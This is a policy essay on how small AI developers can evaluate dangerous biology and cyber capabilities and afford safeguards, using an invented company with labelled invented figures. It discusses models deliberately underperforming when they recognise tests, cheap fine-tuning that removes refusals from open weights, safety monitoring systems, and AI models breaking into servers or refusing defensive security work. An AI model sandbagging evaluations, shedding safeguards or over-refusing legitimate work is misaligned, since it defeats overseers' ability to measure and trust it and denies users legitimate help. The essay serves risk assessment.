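Larkfield's cyber test is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. The test uses 41 flaws found in the Chrome browser's V8 engine after 2023 and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 percent in July 2026, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Larkfield sets its threshold at 15 percent, less than half of Kimi K3's score.

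All the thresholds and scores in this table are invented.

| Benchmark | Area | Larkfield's threshold (invented) | Larkfield's model (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | General ability | 40% | 31% |
| ABC-Bench | Biology | 25% | 17% |
| PaperBench | AI research | 30% | 21% |
| ExploitBench | Cyberattacks | 15% | 18% |

Larkfield trained this model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The model is below three of the thresholds but above the fourth, so the Frontier Measures take effect. Larkfield pays for a full evaluation, which ends on 1 September 2026 and finds none of the dangerous abilities listed in the company's policy. Larkfield then plans a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which will finish in January 2027.

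If the training recipe hasn't changed, the new run uses three times the effective compute of the last evaluated one. The compute rule requires a new evaluation only at four times, or 8 × 10^24, so that rule alone would let Larkfield release the new model untested. But the calendar rule requires an evaluation by 1 March 2027, and if it takes 20 business days, Larkfield has to start by 1 February. The obvious course is to test the new model before releasing it.

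This result depends heavily on Larkfield's training recipe, because the rule counts effective compute. If Larkfield improves its recipe so that each operation does the work of 1.4 old ones, the new run counts as 8.4 × 10^24 operations and the compute rule applies. Any improvement of a third or more is enough. Small developers have the most reason to look for such savings, and Magic has reported a fifty-fold saving. A rule based on raw operations would miss these savings. But outsiders can't easily check a figure for effective compute, because it rests on the developer's own comparisons between old and new recipes.

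The compute rule measures growth from the last fully evaluated model, so a company cannot avoid it by growing in small steps. If Larkfield followed the threefold run with another threefold run and evaluated neither, the second would use nine times the baseline compute.

Between evaluations, METR's template relies on a written safety case. Before Larkfield starts the larger run, it has to argue that the new model won't reach a dangerous level without the right safeguards, and an outside organisation has to approve the argument. Suppose an earlier Larkfield model, trained with 1 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 12 percent on ExploitBench, and the score rose to 18 percent when compute doubled. Tripling compute from there is about 1.6 doublings, so the trend predicts a gain of nine to ten points, to about 28 percent. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and a cautious reviewer would want a check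 during training. In a November 2025 revision of its example framework, METR has developers run light tests at every doubling of effective compute. For Larkfield that means a test at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, where the trend predicts 24 percent. If the partly trained model scored 35 percent, the company would know early that its forecast was wrong.

### Arguing from a model that someone has already assessed

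A developer can also do less testing by arguing that its new model is no more dangerous than one that has already had a full assessment. METR's template allows a loose form of this argument, in which a developer can sometimes show that its model lacks an ability by comparing its general capabilities with those of another model whose evaluation results have been reported.

The EU's Code has a stricter version, for models termed "similarly safe or safer". The Code's safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, and Larkfield's models are below the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk. But METR's example framework turns the rule into policy text that any developer could adopt.

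The comparison needs a "safe reference model". Under the rules that Samwald and colleagues drafted, this model must have been on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025. Otherwise, it must have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, must have received a report on it. In either case, the developer making the comparison needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

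The new model then has to meet these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier, and has no other reason to think that it is.

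A developer that is unsure about the reference model or its own measurements has to allow a safety margin wide enough to cover that uncertainty. It also has to compare the two models separately for each risk, so a model may qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

A developer whose model qualifies is excused from most outside scrutiny. For the risk concerned, it doesn't have to hire external evaluators before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model or, if all its models qualify, a summary of its framework. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the report update that the Code requires every six months for a developer's most capable models. It still has to assess the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference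 model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

These savings make it harder for a small company to earn the public's trust. The AI Office will see the justification, but customers and researchers may see neither an outside evaluation nor a summary.

A small developer that wanted to use a well-known closed model, such as one of Anthropic's, as its reference would probably fail the Code's visibility requirement. The Code assumes that a developer has sufficient visibility into its own models, but into another company's model only if it has all the information it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. A paying customer can run benchmarks and read the published safety documents, but can't inspect the model's design or test a version without safeguards. The Code doesn't explicitly rule out developers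 with less information, so a company could try to argue that it knows enough. It might also be unable to find out whether the AI Office has received the other company's report, since developers can submit these reports privately.

An open-weight model is easier to inspect, but its developer may have kept the training data secret and may never have sent the AI Office a report. Models from before July 2025 need no report, but a new flagship model in late 2026 would probably outscore them.

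That leaves the developer's own models, which seem to be what the drafters had in mind. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk by the founder of SaferAI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's three sizes of model, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them. The rule is much less useful to a small developer that releases one main model at a time, each better than the last, though the developer could apply it to a cheaper, cut-down version of a model it has already assessed.

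### How cheap tests and comparisons go wrong

METR's reference scores date from 2024, and the best models have since far surpassed them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. Almost any competitive new model would therefore exceed a threshold set below GPT-4o's score. Such a low threshold errs on the side of caution, since the worst result is an unnecessary evaluation.

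If a developer updates its thresholds to keep them "well below today's best models", they rise every year whether or not those models are safe. Larkfield made this mistake when it set its ExploitBench threshold at 15 percent because that was less than half of Kimi K3's score. It had no evidence that a model scoring 14 percent was harmless. METR's template requires a committee to approve any change at least two weeks in advance and the company to publish it with links to earlier versions, so outsiders can at least see when a threshold changes.

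The questions and answers of a public benchmark can also get into a model's training data, letting the model score well from memory. For a threshold, this is again a fairly safe error, because the model looks more capable than it is and gets a full evaluation too early. It can be dangerous for a comparison, because if only the reference model has memorised the answers, the new model may score lower despite being more capable.

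A low score can also mislead if the model was tested without documents or a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

Improvements made after the main training run make it harder to decide how much testing a model needs. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of the same model. Moonshot said it had used substantially more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks. It published the weights in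 November.

Suppose Moonshot had fully evaluated Kimi K3 at its release and then followed METR's two repeat rules. The calendar rule would have required the next evaluation in January 2027, two months after the improved model's weights were published. The compute rule would have applied only if the additional training had brought effective compute to four times the original total. METR's November 2025 revision addresses this by requiring light tests after each phase of post-training and a full assessment whenever a model's capabilities change materially. A small developer that publishes weights should adopt both requirements, because it can't withdraw a model that fails a later test.

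*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot also cut hacking data before it released the weights. According to Maier, the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. Yet UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. A developer that tested only exploit writing might have concluded that the model was much less useful to an attacker than it was.

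The comparison can also fail because the models have different safeguards. *CyberDualEval* (2026) gave ten models a large set of cyber tasks, some of which asked for working attack code or for a program proving that a flaw was real. Five of the seven closed models refused every request of either kind. The three open-weight models hardly refused anything: one refused ten times, one five times and one never. Even if an open-weight model did refuse, a user could retrain it not to, and nobody could monitor the copies. An open-weight model with the same abilities as a closed one is therefore not similarly safe. The Code includes safeguards in the comparison, but METR's looser clause compares only capabilities. Comparing capabilities is enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but not to show that it is safe when the reference model has that ability and is safe only because its developer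 controls access.

### Behind the frontier and still dangerous

A developer can avoid all of these errors and still go wrong by asking how far its model trails the frontier instead of whether it has reached a danger level, which is fixed by what a model could help someone do. When even the best models were harmless, trailing the frontier was enough to show that a model was safe. Now that the best models have passed the danger level, a model can trail them and still be dangerous.

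For biology, the leading companies began in mid-2025 to act as if this had happened, so a developer exactly a year behind them had reached the same point by mid-2026. Yet a policy that required full evaluation only for models less than twelve months behind the best would never require one from that developer. For cyberattacks, UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

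The lag is also shorter than many people assume. In July 2026 UK AISI found that the best open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. By December Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model from June, and UK AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held but that openly available models had become more capable. Moonshot's model was a good deal more dangerous even though the company was no nearer to the frontier. These figures are for the best open-weight models. A company like Larkfield may be much further behind, but it will reach the same level later unless it stops improving its models.

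Kimi K3's ExploitBench score was less than half the American average, which headlines in July presented as a large gap. The Decoder also reported that the model's safeguards didn't block work on exploits or offensive operations, and that it was the strongest open-weight model on these tests. These two findings matter more than the American average to an attacker whom the closed models refuse.

A small developer therefore needs at least one threshold that doesn't move with the frontier. It may not have the expertise to work out where danger begins, but it can rely on other companies' judgments. METR's example framework uses three models from mid-2025: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Their developers decided as a precaution that these models might have reached a dangerous level in biology. A developer using the framework presumes that any model of its own with similar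 scores on biological benchmarks has reached that level too, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. It would not publish the weights of such a model.

This argument from similarity favours caution, and a developer can make it without inside knowledge of the other companies' models. It could be too strict, because those companies acted without proof that their models were dangerous. But it gives a developer without biologists a definite line that doesn't move when better models come out.

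### If the same help is already available

The best reply is that a fixed danger level ignores what people can already get. Suppose Larkfield's model can help with a cyberattack, but anyone can download another model that helps just as much. An attacker gains almost nothing from Larkfield's release. If the company withholds the model, its customers lose a useful product and the public is barely safer. On this view, a developer should measure how much risk its model adds to the risk that already exists.

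The argument had support when OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so at least on that test, OpenAI was offering little that people couldn't already download.

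Some frameworks build the idea into their thresholds. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes tests of whether a model could "uniquely enable" a scenario that leads to disaster. Meta used the same phrase in the framework that METR included in its 2025 comparison. Other companies chose baselines that rule out the argument at this stage, because a rival's new model doesn't change them. As METR quotes them, OpenAI compares its models' help with biology against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI.

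The EU's Code accepts the reasoning in one place, where it exempts a model from the security commitment if at least one open-weight model is more capable. The argument is most convincing here, since a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free.

The existence of an equally capable model is a weaker reason to release a dangerous one, because attackers care about more than capability. The existing model also has to be available without working safeguards, which rules out most closed models, and be as cheap and easy to use. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but a future model that matched GLM-5.2's ability at a fraction of the price could add a lot of risk by letting people attack more often.

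The more serious objection is that every developer can make the argument at once. Suppose five companies have each published an equally dangerous model, and there is a 1 percent chance each year of a terrible attack as long as at least one of the models is available. (The figures are invented.) If one company had held back, the chance would still be 1 percent. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, even though the five together have added the whole 1 percent.

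The first company to release such a model can't honestly make this claim, because its release does add risk. It can still say that a competitor will publish something similar next month. If it releases the model on that basis, other companies can then point to that model, and the standard falls for everyone. The standard can also fall gradually. If each new model is allowed to score two points higher than the last because the difference is "negligible", ten releases add up to 20 points without any company taking a large step. Anthropic feared this in 2023, when it left other companies' language models out of its comparison.

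The Code limits this drift by requiring newer reference models to have completed the full assessment. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it qualified by comparison arguably can't serve as the reference for the next one. A voluntary framework lacks this protection unless it includes a similar requirement.

Neither side of this dispute gives a developer a reason to skip the tests. OpenAI could make the added-risk argument for gpt-oss, but it also trained versions of the model to behave as an attacker would want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these versions stayed below its "High" threshold. A small developer can follow the same order with simpler tests, first measuring its model against a fixed danger level, then publishing the result, and only then arguing about what others have already released. A company that hasn't tested its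 model has no basis for claiming that it is no more dangerous than the rest.

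## Testing for dangerous capabilities with a small team

Methods for testing a model cost anywhere from a few dollars to about two million. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from the biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio, ranks the evidence they produce. It places tests that run entirely on a computer above theoretical arguments but below trials in which people attempt real laboratory work with a model's help. Costs rise steeply between the computer tests and the laboratory trials, which SecureBio calls a "cost cliff". A team of two or three people will do nearly all its testing on a computer, so it needs to know how much those results can prove.

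### Question benchmarks

The cheapest test is a set of multiple-choice or short-answer questions that software can grade. It measures what a model knows and, in the better sets, whether the model can apply that knowledge. In BioLP-Bench, for example, the model has to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. METR lists the average expert's score as 38.4 percent and GPT-4o's as 20 percent.

Writing good test questions is expensive. METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to create and that LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Running a finished benchmark on a new model costs a small fraction of that, so a small developer should use existing questions rather than write its own.

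If a model scores badly even though the testers made a real effort to get its best performance, it probably lacks the knowledge, which is good evidence that it doesn't pose the corresponding risk. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because making a weapon takes more than knowing the answers. The largest labs can mostly no longer use these tests to rule out danger, because their models score too high. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A smaller developer whose model scores far below the experts can still use the same benchmark as evidence against the risk.

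A small team still has to check that a low score is accurate. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to read some of the questions and to compare the automatic grader's marks with human judgments on a sample. These checks take little time. Without them, a team could miss that the grader is rejecting correct answers, which would make the model look safer than it is.

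### Coding, cyber and agent tasks

In the next kind of test, the model has to complete a task, such as repairing a program or breaking into a practice computer, and software checks whether it succeeded. These tests cost more because the model may take hundreds of steps on each task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 for one run of a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Testing one agent (a model together with the software that lets it use tools) on a whole suite of such benchmarks cost about $800, but the most expensive run of a single benchmark cost $2,829.

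Repeated test runs can get expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass over one software benchmark cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model it examined, and a development cycle may need dozens of passes. Published costs can also be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found a run listed at $489.29 that should have been $41.76, because the accounting had mishandled the discount for text the model had already processed. Published costs are also mostly based on customer prices, and a developer running its own model on its own machines may pay less. It can get a better estimate by running five tasks and scaling their cost up to the full benchmark.

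Running fewer tasks saves money, but it is riskier for safety tests than for leaderboards. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70 percent and still ranked agents in nearly the right order. Predictions of their actual scores were much less reliable than the rankings when the agents or their software changed. A safety threshold is a score, so a model's rank does little to show whether it has crossed, say, 15 percent. It is safer to save money by stopping once the estimate is precise enough. UK AISI's free optstop tool does this and directs the remaining budget to where the results are still uncertain.

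Long agent tasks need the largest computing budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. That is ten times the tokens needed to answer 1,000 questions at 5,000 tokens each. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost about $2,000, which most companies that train models can afford.

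The larger demand is on the time of someone who can build the test environment, keep it running and work out why the model failed. A model that fails a well-run agent test probably can't do such tasks by itself. It might still help a person who can take over when it gets stuck, so the result is better evidence about autonomous attacks than about assistance to human attackers.

### Why a weak test is falsely reassuring

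Elicitation is the step where a small team is most likely to make a mistake without noticing, because a badly run test produces a low score, just as a harmless model does. The team also has a commercial reason to accept a low score, since it lets the release go ahead.

Weak elicitation can cause large errors. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompting, tools and similar techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A test with weak elicitation can therefore understate a model's ability by more than the fourfold growth that calls for a new evaluation under METR's template. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR found changes in elicitation made much more difference on agent tasks than changes from one model version to the next.

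The token limit is easy to get wrong because it looks like a mere budget setting. In the March study, about 8 percent of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) covered more fields. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model went from reliably completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes to completing ones that take around four hours. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones, so a limit that was adequate last year may now substantially understate what a model can do. But on a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

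Running too few attempts has the same effect. If a model fails a task ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, because a model with that rate would fail ten straight attempts about one time in twenty. After 60 straight failures, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 5 percent. A 5 percent success rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

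Testers can also mistake a refusal for inability. A model whose safeguards make it decline to write an exploit may still be able to write one. This matters most for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes studies that restored supposedly erased knowledge by training a model on fewer than 100 examples. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) helps developers test open-weight models as though their safeguards were gone. In the two model families it examined, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, safeguards made more difference in larger models. The toolkit's measure of danger is rough because it multiplies how often a model answers dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones.

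How much effort is enough? METR's template sets a demanding standard: a task counts as beyond a model only if the model still fails after the kind of effort that a malicious person with the weights might make, including further training. No small team can try everything such a person might try. But the guidance from METR, UK AISI and NAAIMES supports a minimum, without which a negative result isn't worth reporting:

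- Test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.
- Let it reason step by step, and give it a command line and the other tools that the task calls for.
- Raise the token limit until the score stops rising, or report that it was still rising.
- Make repeated attempts and publish how many.
- Read a sample of the failures and fix any that came from the test set-up.
- Run the same test on a model with a known score, to make sure that the software works.

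Interpreting a model's failures takes the most judgment. If a model stops because it typed a command in the wrong format, an attacker could fix the problem in an afternoon, but an inability to form a plan may be much harder to fix. METR (2024) offers guidelines for telling fixable failures from deeper ones, but describes them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Even a careful test can miss an ability if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, a problem that SecureBio considers unsolved.

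### Experts and controlled trials

Expert red-teaming means paying specialists to probe a model for dangerous help. A biologist can ask follow-up questions, notice when an answer is subtly wrong, and judge whether a correct one would matter in practice. If the experts get dangerous help, they have shown that the model can provide it, but a failure shows only that these people couldn't get it in the time they had. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, adds that red-teaming without a comparison group can't show how much a model helps people beyond what they could find with public tools.

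Most of the cost is the experts' time. At an assumed $1,500 a day each, two specialists working for 20 business days would cost $60,000.

A controlled trial can measure how much a model helps people by giving some participants the model and others only the internet. In Amazon's trial, people with a little scientific training planned attacks on paper, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The model sometimes gave expert-quality instructions in all four fields tested (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but it clearly improved people's plans only in the radiological one. A developer that tested only the quality of the model's answers would have concluded that the danger was much broader.

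The biggest trial in a real laboratory cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with access to leading models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. More of the model users succeeded at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), but this difference could have been chance.

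Even this trial couldn't show that the models were harmless. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial mainly showed that a very large effect was unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

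Trials run entirely on a computer are cheaper, but they don't measure performance in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used this approach with two groups of novices, of 10 and 47 people. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those without. Together with the laboratory result, this suggests that a model can help a novice a great deal with computer-based tasks and much less with laboratory work. A small developer can't avoid the cost by running a tiny laboratory trial, either. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, yielded useful lessons about running such studies, but SecureBio regards experiments with about ten people as hardly better than anecdotes.

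METR proposes pooling the work. Companies or governments would pay for perhaps two large trials a year, each covering several models, and developers would use the results to interpret their cheap benchmarks in between. This would suit small developers well, except those that publish weights, because the proposal assumes that a company can still tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial shows more risk than expected.

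### What a small developer can borrow

Software is the easiest thing to get, and a small developer can use all of the following without asking anyone's permission. UK AISI's Inspect is a free program for running evaluations, with many public benchmarks installed. Moonshot, a testing tool from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation (unrelated to the Chinese company of the same name), also comes with many installed. *AstaBench* (2025) builds on Inspect, adding a toolkit that calculates what each test cost at fixed prices so that a team can compare spending from one release to the next. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) provide shared software for agent tests, which they used to run 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000.

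The most relevant tests are harder to obtain. A test that closely follows the steps of making a weapon may be dangerous to publish, and publication lets the answers leak into training data. UK AISI keeps the cyber tasks in its March study private. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes an industry-funded biology benchmark whose release was awaiting a review of whether it would spread hazardous information. The forum also helped pay for the laboratory trial, whose full results a small developer can read for free.

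Outside evaluators work mainly for the largest labs. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes several major projects with frontier labs and a move towards licensing its tests. A small company could ask for a licence, but it would compete with those labs for the time of the same few specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that its most basic level of outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more. Magic, for example, could pay as much for the basic audit as it did to train its smaller 2026 base model. These estimates cover a broad review of a company's practices. A narrower audit, such as checking how the tests were set up and repeating a sample of the results, should cost far less.

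A small developer can offer evaluators generous access to its model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time. It distinguishes three levels of access, from ordinary use of the model with minimal information up to full access to its internal workings. Generous access costs a small company much less than an audit does, and an open-weight developer has already released the most sensitive part, the weights.

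Government institutes test models from companies other than the largest labs. UK AISI has tested open-weight models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, all among the strongest of their kind. A developer whose model is powerful and widely available therefore has reason to expect attention, but not every startup can book a test. For most small developers, practical government help consists of Inspect, the guidance from NAAIMES and UK AISI's public elicitation checklist.

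### What smaller developers have reported

Little is public about smaller developers' own tests. Z.ai gave one of the more informative accounts, about its model GLM-4.6, in answers to the Future of Life Institute in 2025. The company said that outside evaluators had tested the model for cyberattack ability, scheming (pursuing hidden goals) and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) before the company used it widely in-house. Z.ai named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under a government ministry, as its partner for "general safety issues".

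Z.ai's stated terms for evaluators were better than those of some much larger companies. It said it had provided a version without refusal training or filters, set no limit on queries, and let evaluators publish after release without its approval. Google DeepMind capped its evaluators' queries, and OpenAI's evaluators needed the company's approval to publish findings from pre-release tests.

But the institute's entry gives no scores, doesn't list biological or chemical weapons among the subjects tested, and omits how many attempts the model had and how long it could work. The entry shows that somebody tested GLM-4.6 under good conditions, but not whether the model was dangerous. For DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the institute found no mention of outside safety tests.

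Open-weight developers with more money have left similar gaps. Meta's model card for Llama 4 Maverick mentions a trial of whether the model helped novices with dangerous tasks, but gives no results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says that outsiders know very little about the quality of most of the largest labs' biology tests, and doubts that the wish to keep hazardous information private fully explains this. A small developer that published its scores along with its token limits, number of attempts and tools would give readers more information than many richer companies do.

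### What two or three people can do for one release

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with 40 staff, gives three people 20 business days, or 60 staff days in all, to test a major release. The staff days, the cost of running the question benchmarks and the biologist's fee below are assumptions. The other amounts use typical costs from Ndzomga and UK AISI.

| Work | Staff days | Money |
|---|---|---|
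| Biology and chemistry question benchmarks | 5 | $100 |
| One pass over a suite of public agent benchmarks | 5 | $800 |
| 40 cyber tasks, five attempts each, in three rounds of improved elicitation | 25 | $6,000 |
| Five days of a biologist's time to review answers | 3 | $7,500 |
| Written report with scores, limits and known gaps | 7 | none |
| **Total** | **45** | **$14,400** |

Larkfield will probably need the remaining 15 days to deal with broken software and surprising results. For a minor update, the team might need only a week to repeat the question benchmarks and the cyber tasks that the last model came closest to solving. A company that can afford to train a model can afford $14,400, but it may struggle to spare three capable engineers for a month.

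Larkfield has to pay for outside expertise in biology. It should also pay an outsider to repeat some of its tests, since the people who ran them work for the company that wants to release the model. It will have to do without its own laboratory trial, which is acceptable as long as the model does badly on a well-run set of biology questions, because that cheaper test is then sufficient. If the model matches systems that other companies have treated as dangerous, Larkfield should presume that its own is dangerous too. It can't afford the tests that might show otherwise, so it would have to protect the model accordingly or not release it.

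## Safeguards and security that a smaller developer can afford

The protections available for a dangerous model depend mainly on who runs it. A developer that keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents can check every request, cut off a customer and change its rules quickly, but it loses these controls once it publishes the weights. A small company can afford most of the basic measures for a model it serves itself, but spending money adds very little protection to a model that anyone can download.

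### Models that the developer runs

The cheapest safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. This adds almost nothing to running costs, but people keep finding wordings that get past the refusals, and the refusals also block honest work. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes an example of the second problem. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but those models refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai.

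A filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a filter that reads all the traffic increases computation by roughly its size divided by the main model's size. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, serves a model with 100 billion parameters. A filter with 1 billion parameters would add about 1 percent to its computing bill. Sending 2 percent of the traffic on to a reviewing model as large as the main one would add another 2 percent. Anthropic's first published design, from early 2025, added about 24 percent, but the company later reported one that added about 1 percent.

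Monitoring covers a whole session or account, because someone can split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review the model's actions and reasoning.

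That 20 percent is a poor guide to the cost of monitoring customers, because the system covers OpenAI's own work. It monitors training runs and tests in which capable models use tools, along with all tool use by Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Larkfield could spend far less on monitoring a customer chatbot, but it might need something closer to OpenAI's system if it offers coding agents that work for hours with access to a company's files.

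A small company will find it harder to staff the system than to pay for the computing. OpenAI's teams get an urgent alert if a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, and they have 30 minutes to show that it's a false alarm or pause the activity. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, and Larkfield has only three people on safety. Routine false alarms also take time. If customers hold 100,000 conversations a day and the filter wrongly flags one in a thousand, checking them at five minutes each takes more than eight hours a day. Larkfield could more credibly promise that its software will suspend a suspicious account automatically and that a person will review it by the next working day, although some honest customers would lose a day's work.

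Small developers can check who their customers are more easily than large ones. A company with 200 business customers can find out what each one does, which isn't possible with hundreds of millions of users. METR's template suggests that developers consider limiting access to verified users when a model could do serious damage in cybersecurity. Such checks also let a developer relax its refusals for a hospital's security team without relaxing them for everyone. They matter most where the developer installs a model on a customer's own machines and can't monitor it afterwards. Staged access, in which a few partners use the model before everyone else, mainly takes time.

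Under METR's template, a developer can release a model that has reached its threshold for chemical and biological weapons only if these safeguards are robust enough to keep malicious users from getting meaningful help. To show this, the developer has to pay skilled people to attack the safeguards, and the attacks may succeed.

### What changes when anyone can download the weights

Once strangers have copied a model, its developer cannot find or delete the copies. The developer's filters, monitoring and customer checks also stop working, because they are separate from the model and anyone with a copy can run it without them.

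A model keeps its trained refusals when a user downloads its weights, but the user can remove them with further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps of such training, or fewer. The longest attack in the paper, on a fairly small model, ran for about 10,000 steps and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. At an assumed $4 an hour for each processor, that attack would cost $136, and a few hundred steps would cost a few dollars.

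A customer can even remove a safeguard by accident. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, trains a model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal processing. O'Brien and colleagues found that it quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could do the same damage.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

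If a model never learned something, an attacker has less to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the nonprofit EleutherAI and UK AISI, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed in how much biology the researchers had removed from the training text.

Their filter worked in two stages. Software searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, and any document with at least two of them went to a small model trained to recognise hazardous biology. The word search flagged between 8 and 9 percent of documents, and the rest needed no further check. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document.

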